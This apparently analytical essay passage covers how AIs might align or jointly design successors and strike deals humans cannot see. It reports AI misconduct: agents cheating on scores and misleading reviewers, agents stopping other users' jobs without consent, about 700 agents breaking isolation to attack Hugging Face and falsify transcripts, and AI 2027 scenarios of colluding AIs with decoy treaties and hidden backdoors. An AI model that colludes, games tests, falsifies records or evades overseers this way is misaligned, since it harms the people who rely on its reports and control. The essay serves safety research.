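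*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies this problem for agents that reason by formal proof. Such an agent acts only if it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action achieves its goal. The aim is for the agent to build a successor with the same axioms, goal and rule. Agents that can do this are said to "tile", because they repeat like tiles on a floor.

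Suppose the goal is to keep a paperclip factory open. The parent doesn't know what the successor will do, but it knows that the successor will first prove that its action keeps the factory open. To conclude from this that the factory will stay open, the parent must be able to show that whatever its own axioms prove is true.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. Let S be any statement, such as "the factory stays open". If a set of axioms proves "if these axioms prove S, then S is true", then it also proves S. The proof relies on Gödel's earlier result that no consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

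1. Suppose the axioms prove "if these axioms prove S, then S is true".
2. Add "S is false" as a new axiom. The enlarged set can now prove that the original axioms do not prove S.
3. If the original axioms do not prove S, adding "S is false" to them cannot cause a contradiction. The enlarged set can prove this too, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's result, the enlarged set must be inconsistent. Since adding "S is false" causes a contradiction, the original axioms prove S.

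A parent that trusted its successor's proofs in general would accept, for every statement S, that S is true if the successor can prove it. By Löb's theorem, the parent could then prove every S, including "0 = 1", which would make its reasoning worthless. The parent can safely trust the successor only about statements the parent can already prove, which defeats the purpose of building something smarter.

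A parent system can trust its successor if it assumes more than the successor does, by having an extra axiom stating that everything the successor's axioms prove is true. The successor lacks that axiom, so it can trust only a still weaker system. A parent with ten such axioms, each stating that whatever the axioms below it prove is true, could start a line of ten trusted generations, but the tenth could not build a successor that it trusted to reason as well as itself.

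### What later work has eased

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed partial remedies. In one, the axioms refer to a number without giving its size, and each generation trusts the next with that number reduced by one. All the generations can then share the same axioms, because none of them knows how much trust is left. Loosening the rules too far causes a different failure, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. An agent that must eventually press a button reasons that it can wait, because its successor has the same goal and will press it. The successor reasons the same way, so no agent ever presses the button.

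Another approach is to replace proof with probability. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the procedure learns to rely on its own later probabilities. Roughly, if it learns that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90 per cent, it gives the statement about that probability already. However, the guarantee holds only in the long run, and the procedure needs an impractical amount of computing. The guarantee also covers later stages of the same reasoner, which is a much easier case than a new design partly built by a rival. It concerns beliefs rather than values, so a successor could predict the results of its actions perfectly and still pursue the wrong ones.

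Language models don't need proofs to act, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent them from aligning a successor. Developers already trust models based on tests. But tests only sample situations the designers can set up, and a more capable successor will reach situations beyond those.

### What a second designer changes

When two AIs design a successor together, they have to check for sabotage as well as mistakes. Suppose the successor will face a million kinds of decision and mistakenly favours staples too much in 1 per cent of them. Testing 500 kinds at random would have a 99 per cent chance of revealing the fault. If the staple AI had instead deliberately planted a fault in only one kind of decision, perhaps what to do once the contributors have shut down, the same tests would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding it.

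Two AIs could agree on every line of a successor's code and still fail to pass on their agreed values, because the software that builds the successor could alter it. Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) describes a tampered compiler, the tool that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler added a secret way in to the program that checks users' passwords, and it added the same tampering to any new compiler it produced. An inspector reading the source code of both programs would find nothing wrong. Two AIs could guard against this by each building the successor with its own tools and comparing the results bit by bit.

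If the two AIs relied on formal proofs, they might have to give the successor axioms that both could vouch for. The successor could then prove less from its axioms than either AI could from its own, although it might be faster and better informed.

A second designer also helps, because a suspicious partner has good reason to look for mistakes, including honest ones. And in Dai's scheme the contributors don't have to inspect each other's minds, because they can watch the successor being built from scratch. They only have to keep cooperating until it is finished.

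### Programs that read each other's code

That last condition is a prisoner's dilemma. Each AI can build honestly or tamper, and the table shows the first AI's payoff for each combination.

| First AI | Partner builds honestly | Partner tampers |
|---|---|---|
| Builds honestly | 2 | 0 |
| Tampers | 3 | 1 |

Each AI scores higher by tampering, whatever its partner does, but if both tamper they get 1 each instead of 2. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers players who each submit a program that can read the other's code before it chooses. One program builds honestly if the other's code is identical to its own and tampers otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 2. If one player switches to any other program, the partner's program tampers and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

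This arrangement is brittle because a single extra space in one program would end the cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other even if their code is quite different. Let S be the statement "both programs cooperate". If a proof of S existed, each program would find it and cooperate, so S would be true. The axioms can prove this conditional, and by Löb's theorem they therefore prove S. Both programs find the proof and cooperate. The same theorem stops a parent from trusting its successor's proofs in general.

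Searching for proofs is impractical for large AIs, but simulation may work instead. *Robust Program Equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) describes a program that cooperates with a small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, but every level has a 5 per cent chance of ending in cooperation. The chain stops after about 20 levels on average, and each level above copies the cooperation. Against a program that always tampers, this one loses out only 5 per cent of the time.

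All these results assume that a referee runs exactly the code that each player submitted. Negotiating AIs have no referee, so one of them could display FairBot's code and run something else. An AI that always displayed its true code might also suffer, because a rival could search that code for weaknesses. Hardware that both sides had inspected, or joint monitoring of the site where the successor is built, could take the referee's place.

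Letting AIs read each other's code also doesn't determine which terms they agree on. Tennenholtz showed that programs can enforce any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. A program that cooperates only on a split that leaves its partner a tenth of the resources can be as stable as one that cooperates only on an even split.

### Trained networks are harder to check than code

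An inspector reading ordinary source code might find a line that sets the paperclip priority to 0.6 and trace every part of the program that uses the number, but a trained network has no such line. Proofs about networks are possible, but only on a small scale. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, each with 300 units. Each unit can be active or inactive, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Their software rules out most combinations without trying them, but they also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that the running time of every known method grows explosively in the worst case.

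A proof also needs an exact statement to prove. A rule such as "advise a turn to the right whenever another aircraft is close on the left" can be stated in terms of a network's inputs and outputs. Nobody knows how to do this for "pursue the agreed compromise", which is about effects on the world.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a hostile trainer can make a model misbehave on inputs that carry a secret digital signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible amount of testing can distinguish the altered model from an unaltered one. For one simple type of model, the backdoor stays hidden even from an inspector who has all the network weights and the training data. The result about inspection doesn't extend to large language models, but the result about testing is enough to show that two AIs can't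 rely on testing a network that one of them trained alone.

Two AIs designing a successor could agree on the training data, its order and the random starting numbers, then each run the training separately and compare the final network weights. A match would show that neither had interfered with the training, but not that the training produces the agreed goal. The data could also still carry one side's attitudes, as correct science answers did in *Imprinting*.

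Dai's suggestion to copy the parts of each contributor that score outcomes has a related problem. Those parts score descriptions that the rest of the AI supplies. If the successor describes the world in new terms, the copied parts may receive inputs unlike any they were trained on, so the goal they express could change even though their weights have not.

### Is alignment as hard for AIs as for humans?

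If humans can't reliably give an AI the goals they want, an AI may have the same trouble with its successor. *Alignment might be hard for us and easy for them* (frmsaul, 2026) describes an argument that this would slow an intelligence explosion, the feedback loop in which AIs build ever better AIs. An AI worried about its successor's goals might put off capabilities research until it understood alignment better, or refuse to build a successor at all. frmsaul accepts that this is possible but disputes that it follows from alignment being hard for humans.

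One reason it gives is that machine values may be "wider" than human ones. An AI might be satisfied with a wider range of outcomes, just as robots can work in a wider range of temperatures than humans find comfortable. Most people, by contrast, would see a future in which everyone seemed happy but nobody had any inner experience as a disaster, even though it had almost everything they asked for.

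An AI could be much more likely to be satisfied with its successor if it doesn't need every value to carry over. Suppose it wants the successor to care about ten things, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of carrying over. If it needs all ten, it has a 60 per cent chance of being satisfied, compared with 99.9 per cent if any seven are enough.

Wide values, which a near miss can still partly satisfy, are different from simple ones. A paperclip maximiser has a simple goal, but a successor that made almost-paperclips would be worth nothing to it. Language models have learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so they may have picked up the narrowness of human values as well as the values themselves. In a merger, an AI with wide values would find it easier to accept a joint successor, but it would also have less reason to object if its partner departed from the agreed terms.

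AIs have some practical advantages over human designers. An AI can start a successor from its own network weights and judge millions of training examples at little cost. But if it trained the successor by today's methods, it would produce another network that nobody can read, including the two AIs themselves, even if their weights were similar.

An AI might still build a successor even if it judged that passing on the agreed values was too hard. Human developers often think that alignment is unsolved and build more capable models anyway, partly because their rivals will. Two AIs in that position could agree to wait, but each would have to verify that the other was waiting.

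### Experiments in which AIs align other AIs

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents a task close to designing a successor. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them and shared the results.

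Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one it closed. For example, a method that raised a model's result on a test from 60 to 80 per cent closed half the gap. The researchers combined several tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. The agents improved all ten scores. For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on another test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not generalise.

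The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the human ideas covered, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. The agents had an advantage, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent costs about $4 an hour and the researchers paid people $150, so many attempts are affordable.

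Another experiment came closer to designing a real successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, which needed only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released model.

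So an AI can already push a stronger model towards specified behaviour, but the specification came from humans and took the form of tests. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a successor would go through if it kept learning.

Monitoring caught agents cheating on 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a test, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan, with some cases counted more than once. None of these became a reported method. Unlike a contributor to a merger, however, the agents had no stake in what the trained model would value.

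Several agents worked on each model, but they were copies with the same instructions, so they are a poor guide to a merger between rivals. Their ideas also tended to be similar, and in the sycophancy runs 98 per cent of the proposed methods used the same basic technique. Two designers from similar backgrounds might approve each other's mistakes because they think alike. A more direct experiment would give two AIs different target behaviours, have them train one model to an agreed compromise, and reward each for secretly tilting the result. The researchers could then count how often each AI noticed the other's tampering.

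### Goals that no test measures

In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), frmsaul argues that people can delegate "number-go-up" tasks even to AIs they don't trust, because anyone can check the resulting number. This might help rival AIs too. If they can write their whole agreement as a set of tests, neither needs to trust the other's work, although each would want to keep some of the tests secret. But somebody still has to decide what to measure, and it is hard to measure whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

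*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tasks could defeat automated alignment even if the AIs are honest. If a generation of AIs finds no way to align the next one, everyone at least knows it. It is worse if the AIs produce convincing research with an error that neither they nor humans notice, because they then go ahead with false confidence. In a merger, the contributors might already have handed over their resources and shut down, leaving nobody to correct the mistake.

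Present models seem to be poor judges of research they can't test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers score AI safety proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt strongly about which was better. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with these verdicts 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 25.

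These verdicts are human opinions, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would also lose marks for disagreeing with them. No evidence suggests this happened, but the test couldn't detect it. Two AIs judging a proposed successor would face a similar difficulty, and they would have no panel of experts whose verdicts they both accepted.

In *What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?*, Naam (2026) let models edit the documents that define their guiding principles, without an external target. Every model added rules to make itself more honest and to protect humans from harm more diligently. Each also put the wellbeing of users and society above that of the company that created it.

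Naam calls the experiment "surprisingly positive", and most people would probably prefer the edited documents, but the result is less reassuring as evidence that values persist. The original documents balanced the interests of several parties, and each model shifted that balance against one of them. A successor with the same freedom might reduce a contributor's priority because it sincerely thought the change was an improvement. A model trained on the rewritten document also might not behave as the text describes.

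### Perfect delegation or continued drift

If AIs learn to pass on their values reliably, each generation could build a more capable one with exactly the same values, and the values that AIs held at the start would shape everything afterwards. If they don't, values would keep drifting, partly at random and partly because some values help their holders compete.

Competition can favour drift even when every AI would rather avoid it. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources. The careful one checks each successor thoroughly, which prevents drift but limits its growth to 60 per cent per generation. The careless one doubles its resources every generation, but each new successor has a 25 per cent chance of permanently abandoning the original goal. After ten generations, the careful line has 110 times its starting resources, all devoted to its goal. The careless line has 1,024 times its starting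 resources, but on average only about 58 times the starting amount still serves the original goal. The careless AI would therefore have served its own goal better by checking. Even so, its descendants hold nine-tenths of the two lines' combined resources, and most of them probably pursue other goals.

An AI that imitated its careless rivals during the competition, planning to return to its own values afterwards, would have to keep those values intact through many rapid redesigns, which it may not be able to do. An AI that wants its successors to be powerful, whatever they value, avoids this problem and has little to check. Selection could therefore favour AIs that care only moderately about passing on their values. It would not favour complete indifference, because lineages that preserve nothing also lose the traits that make them competitive.

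Merging would weaken this pressure. If all the major AIs merged into one system, it would have no outside rival to keep up with and could take as long as it liked to design each successor, although its parts might still compete with one another.

### Successors that are meant to change

Some people would not want perfect delegation even if it were possible. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that humans should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values change as they reflect, because otherwise the future may preserve the moral mistakes of the twenty-first century.

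Population ethics illustrates how serious such a mistake could be. Totalism holds that a population is better the more total welfare it contains. Critical-level theories hold that adding a happy person is an improvement only if that person's welfare exceeds a certain level. Suppose the available resources could support either 10,000 people with a welfare of 1 or ten people with a welfare of 10. Under totalism, these populations are worth 10,000 and 100. With a critical level of 2, which is subtracted from each person's welfare, they are worth −10,000 and 80. The better population under one theory is nearly worthless or worse under the other, so a successor that could never change its mind might lose almost all the achievable value because its designers chose the wrong theory.

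Bentham's Bulldog proposes that humans wait until AIs have fairly stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and until there is strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming. If there is no moral truth, the essay suggests that the AIs act as a parliament would, with each moral theory represented in proportion to the share of humans who would accept it after ideal reflection. This is also a compromise goal, but its priorities depend on reflection that has not happened yet.

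This argument has little force for an AI that only wants paperclips, since it doesn't regard its goal as a belief that could be mistaken. It matters more for AIs with moral views and for humans who help decide what a joint successor values. These AIs and humans could agree on a rule for revising the successor's goal instead of agreeing on the goal, much as Critch and Russell's agent keeps a fixed rule while its priorities change.

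A rule that lets the successor change its values in response to arguments would be harder to verify than a fixed goal. The designers would have to predict how the successor would respond to arguments that nobody has thought of yet, and tell a change of mind from a malfunction. A designer who wanted to secretly add its own goal could do so indirectly, by making the successor slightly too easy to persuade and later giving it an argument prepared in advance.

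## Whether agreements between AIs make outcomes more predictable to humans

Two AIs that design a successor together know what they agreed and can check each other's work, while everyone else has to predict the result without that knowledge. Whether a value-merging agreement makes prediction easier depends on what would have happened without it and on how much of the agreement outsiders can read.

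### A settled result in place of a contest

A contest between powerful AIs is hard to forecast because the outcome may depend on something nobody knows beforehand, such as which side first finds a flaw in the other's defences. A deal removes that source of uncertainty, because an observer who knows how the AIs have agreed to divide the world can predict the outcome without knowing who would have won a war.

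A merger also leaves fewer agents to model. Twenty AIs with different goals form 190 pairs, and any pair might trade, fight or ally against a third. A single successor has no such relations to work out, although its methods may still be hard to guess. *Cooperation with and between AGIs*, a 2022 blog post, gives the example of companies that pay employees in shares. Everyone then wants higher profits, and managers tend to plan less centrally because they trust employees more. The post uses this to argue that a shared goal need not produce a single plan, so an observer could know that a successor wants paperclips without knowing where it will build the factories.

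The terms of a merger also have to be exact, because neither AI could check a proposed successor against a vague deal. A precise version must therefore exist somewhere, and humans might be able to obtain it. The technology that merging requires could help them too. In an appendix to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that binding a superintelligence to a treaty will be easy once developers can reliably align one to a written specification. If AIs can merge their values, somebody knows how to give an AI a chosen goal, and humans with the same knowledge might be able to check what the successor wants. But the AIs might keep that knowledge to themselves. In the *AI 2027* story, an American AI called Agent-4 mostly works out how to interpret neural networks and hides what it has learned, because it plans to align the next AI to itself.

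Merging many AIs could produce a more predictable goal than any of them had alone. Suppose humans build 100 AIs whose goals approximate human values, but the priority each gives to wilderness is typically off by 0.1. If their errors are independent and they merge on equal terms, their average priority will typically be off by only 0.01. If an error they all share accounts for half the variance, the average will typically be off by about 0.07. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* calls it "wildly optimistic" to expect mostly independent errors, and AIs that learned from similar data by similar methods would probably share many of them.

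### A forecast for paperclips and staples

The paperclip and staple AIs can illustrate how much a deal might help an observer predict the outcome. Suppose without a deal they would fight over one unit of resources, and the paperclip AI would have a 60 per cent chance of winning everything. An observer who bet on the paperclip AI would be wrong 40 per cent of the time.

If the AIs instead merge, have square-root utilities and give paperclips a priority of 0.6, the successor will devote 69 per cent of the resources to paperclips and 31 per cent to staples. An observer who knows these terms can forecast the split with certainty. But suppose the utilities are linear and the observer knows only that the priority lies between 0.4 and 0.7, with every value equally likely. The successor makes only paperclips if the priority is above 0.5, which covers two-thirds of that range. A bet on paperclips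 would be wrong 33 per cent of the time, so the observer can predict the outcome little better than in the contest.

| Situation | Paperclip priority, as far as the observer knows | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Contest | None | 60% chance of all paperclips, 40% chance of all staples |
| Deal, square-root utilities | 0.6 | 69% paperclips, 31% staples |
| Deal, square-root utilities | 0.4 to 0.7 | Between 31% and 84% paperclips |
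| Deal, linear utilities | 0.6 | All paperclips |
| Deal, linear utilities | 0.4 to 0.7 | 67% chance of all paperclips, 33% chance of all staples |

With linear utilities, better information about the priority can make the forecast worse. A leak that narrowed the range to 0.45–0.55 would leave the observer with even odds of all paperclips or none. With square-root utilities, the same leak would put the paperclip share between 40 and 60 per cent.

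In the linear case, neither AI would accept a deal certain to give it nothing. Each might accept a deal if the final priority depended on something still unknown, such as what an inspection of both sides' weapons would find. The AIs themselves would then be unsure of the result when they signed.

People may accurately predict an outcome and still dislike it. In every row of the table, all the resources go to paperclips and staples, which leaves none for people to grow food.

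A deal can also make the future more certain but worse on average. In the later scenario from AI Futures Project, two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and the Chinese Deep-2, put their chance of taking over the world at 10 per cent. They instead agree to divide space with Elara-3, an AI loyal to the United States. Deep-2 gets half, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 manages the remaining quarter for America and its allies. If humans would have kept all of space whenever a takeover failed, they give up an expected 90 per cent of it for a certain 25 per cent. Humans might still be right to accept, because even a failed takeover could kill a great many people.

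### Terms that humans cannot see

That 25 per cent would have been hard to forecast. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably have lost an open war, yet they got three-quarters of space because they had secretly gained access to weapons and knew that Elara-3 wanted to avoid the deaths a war would cause. An observer who ranked the AIs by their visible strength would have expected almost the opposite result.

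AIs that bargain with each other have reasons to hide or exaggerate their strengths. A secret weapon may be worth less once the other side knows about it, and a weak side may pretend to have weapons it lacks. In an online discussion of AI mergers, one participant suggested that the AIs could promise a larger priority to whichever side proved a hidden advantage during the successor's construction. That might let them reach a deal, but to forecast the successor, humans would need to know both the promise and what the proof revealed. Another participant thought it almost impossible for humans to predict how such bargaining would go.

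Humans may also be unable to read an agreement whose terms are exact for the AIs, because it may not be written in words. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* predicts that AIs will exchange neural representations directly instead of reducing a messy concept to a single word.

In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Yudkowsky argues that humans can't take part in agreements between superintelligences because they can't reason reliably about the AIs' code. He expects that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other but not with humanity. He also thinks that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent, even if humans have set them against each other.

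In his example, one AI designs tiny machines and secretly wants staples, while a second AI checks the designs on behalf of humans and secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has a reason to approve them, even though the designer doesn't know what the checker wants. In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside a design, and the checker can see that this superintelligence would divide the universe between them. The humans would then build a joint successor without knowing that the two AIs had made a deal.

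A commenter on Dai's 2019 post drew a similar lesson from history. European powers fought each other constantly, yet they divided much of Africa and Asia among themselves more or less peacefully. Anyone facing colonisation who expected protection from the rules and rivalries that restrained the Europeans would have been disastrously wrong. The commenter added that groups able to coordinate against weaker ones have often failed to make peace among themselves. If AIs followed that pattern, humans would lose their say and still be unable to predict the outcome.

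If Yudkowsky is right, humans can predict that a deal between AIs will leave humans out, which is its most important feature, without knowing any of its terms. His argument depends on the AIs being able to verify each other's commitments, which he says AIs of human-level intelligence can't do.

Others doubt that AIs would reach such agreements so readily. Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, finds the deal between the American and Chinese AIs implausible because one is so much stronger than the other and negotiation has its own drawbacks. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* notes that evolution selected humans heavily for the ability to model one another, and that developers will probably emphasize this ability less in AIs. It therefore expects that AIs of roughly human ability would not yet be close to sharing a goal, but leaves open how long they would take to get there and what humans would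 gain from the delay.

### A treaty with two meanings

One ending of *AI 2027* shows how a joint successor could mislead the people it is supposed to reassure. The American and Chinese superintelligences offer to end an arms race by replacing themselves with Consensus-1, which the treaty describes as an AI that wants both countries, and everyone else, to flourish. International monitors watch the Americans replace their old AI with it, and China follows a similar procedure. The monitors can confirm that the right program is running, but the program serves the two AIs that designed it.

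Consensus-1 then waits unusually long before it turns on humans, because waiting makes success more likely. Each week without treachery increases people's trust. Anyone who forecasts its behaviour from its record therefore becomes more confident in a wrong forecast.

In the other ending, the American AI, Safer-4, is loyal to its makers and the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, is not. DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China in return for resources in space. The two AIs agree on a real treaty and a decoy for the public, and they design Consensus-1 to enforce both. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells China only about the decoy. A few years later, the AIs help overthrow the Chinese government.

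Both governments had the same public treaty, but only one could foresee what the successor would do, because its own AI had told it the truth.

Once the replacement is well under way, the bargain is hard to break. If 30 per cent of a country's AI infrastructure already runs the new system, a government that reneges has to fight that 30 per cent as well as everything its adversary has. This makes the future more predictable for people who know the real terms, but those who have read only the decoy may discover the truth too late to act on it.

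Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that they are guessing what strategy AIs more capable than the best humans would use, so their story is more useful as an example of what a treaty inspection could miss than as a forecast.

### One agent for everyone or one agent each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the first side's case. It compares how well AI agents share a limited resource when one agent serves all the users and when each user has a separate agent. The experiment used five recent models and 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers competing to get fixes into a software release, patients needing urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups ordering food or booking trips together. In the main comparison, separate agents could message one another.

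The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings.

| Setting and measure | Separate agents | One agent |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best achievable value | 30% | 64% |
| Software release: share of the best achievable value | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic, with facts spread over several calls: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70% | 85% |

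In the fourth setting, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured it about twice as often as separate agents did.

These measure performance, and a group can perform badly but predictably. The software setting comes closer to measuring predictability. An observer who knew how valuable each fix was might expect agents to merge the most valuable first. When a single agent merged the fixes, this forecast gave the right order for 97 to 100 per cent of pairs. With separate agents, it was right for only 19 to 49 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the order were random. A figure as low as 19 per cent suggests that the agents were following some other pattern, which an observer might be able to learn, but not from the users' priorities alone.

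The observer would also need to know which models were involved and how large the group was. In the computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent.

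But stating the priorities openly to separate agents may achieve much of what merging them would. When Paliskara and colleagues told separate Opus 5 agents the release manager's order of priorities, the agents did about as well as a team that also had a leader, which achieved 97 per cent of the best possible value. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent across all scenarios, above the single agent's 84.3 per cent.

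The single agent in these experiments differs greatly from a joint successor. It had no goals of its own to give up, nobody bargained over how much each user should count, and a person could replace it at any time. The experiments also didn't include what worries the other side most, an agent making a secret deal against the users.

### Reconstructing a coalition

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI worked together on their own initiative during a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.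 Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

Once the group began the attack, its members were fairly predictable. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. Someone reading the board at the start of the attack could have guessed that nearly any of them would join.

The group was much harder to understand from outside, even afterwards. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and about $400,000 of free computing. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact information that wasn't public. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts.

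The investigators at first thought that a word recurring in the messages referred to a project stage, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They also had to discover that much of the agents' behaviour came from a false belief that the scoring software would check how they had obtained their answers. Because of this belief, the agents put great effort into faking the evidence. According to METR, the software made no such check. A forecaster who knew the real scoring rules but not what the agents believed would have been puzzled by this effort.

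The agents in this coalition shared an aim, so it is weak evidence of how AIs would divide the world between rival goals. They didn't agree on priorities, bind themselves to a compromise or build a successor, and their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. A few risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which is a little like a contributor giving up its goal, but the agents recruiting them often chose those with little budget left. The agents also wrote much of their reasoning in English, which superintelligences making a secret deal might not do.

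### What would make an agreement legible

The simplest requirement is that the AIs publish their terms. A forecaster would need their utility functions, the common scale, the priorities and, if the priorities change with events, each AI's starting beliefs. The AIs might refuse to reveal the military secrets behind their bargaining positions, but the forecaster wouldn't need those secrets because the priorities already reflect them. If the goals are linear, the AIs would have to state the priorities precisely.

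AIs that wanted to mislead humans would have good reason to publish a clear, reassuring agreement as a decoy, so a published text is useful only if it is tied to the successor the AIs actually build.

Humans could also insist on being parties to the deal, which would let them ask questions, demand changes and refuse to sign. According to *Cooperation with and between AGIs*, it is quite possible that humans will have enough bargaining power to get some of their values into a shared utility function. That power would probably be greatest while humans still control the factories and electricity that the successor needs.

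Yudkowsky objects that a human signatory couldn't tell what the AIs' code commits them to. The AIs would also struggle to verify the human's commitments, because the human has no source code to show and may be voted out of office. Both sides could rely on hardware they had each inspected, or humans could send an AI to negotiate for them. But an AI negotiator helps only if it is loyal, and in *AI 2027* the Chinese government wrongly believes that its negotiator is.

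Even when humans take part in an agreement between AIs, very few of them may learn what it really does. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, only top American officials learn that the AIs have divided up space. Everyone else, including the other governments that sign the public treaty, believes that Consensus-1 exists to control AI weapons. The agreement makes the future more predictable for those officials but probably less predictable for the rest of the world.

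Outside checks on the successor could reveal a decoy. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano argues that verifying work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field of research and development. If so, humans might be able to check a successor they could never have designed. Yudkowsky's earlier *AGI Ruin* argues that people can't work out all the real-world consequences of an AI's output by inspecting it, and that a sufficiently aware AI can choose its visible behaviour to deceive them. Christiano's rule seems most reliable when the checker knows what a fault would look like, but it is weaker against designers who have deliberately hidden one, as the research on undetectable backdoors shows.

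Humans could ask other AIs to help find secret clauses in these agreements. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* describes proposals by the researcher Eric Drexler for making collusion harder, such as using many different critics, giving them no memory of earlier tasks and telling each only what it needs to know. If ten critics each have an independent 20 per cent chance of exposing a secret clause, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will, but only a 20 per cent chance if they all think alike and so succeed or fail together. The critics may also all keep quiet if the clause gives each of them a share of the universe. The post estimates only a 50 per cent chance that Drexler's ideas would provide enough time to find a more stable solution, partly because typical developers may not bother with the precautions.

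An AI that honestly reports another AI's misalignment may still fail to convince anyone. In the scenario from the AI Futures Project, Elara-3 and Agent-4 spend a week testing each other, and Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against humans. But Agent-4 has already altered its own records, and it points to suspicious moments in Elara-3's records. Human scientists find the results ambiguous. The President shuts Agent-4 down anyway, because the experts judge it more likely than not to be misaligned.

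A full investigation of misbehaving agents could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Replacing the world's AI chips takes several months in one ending of *AI 2027*, and in the scenario from AI Futures Project the AIs need nearly a year to make enough new chips. An investigation could therefore finish before the handover does, but humans would have to be willing to stop the handover on evidence as ambiguous as the evidence against Agent-4.
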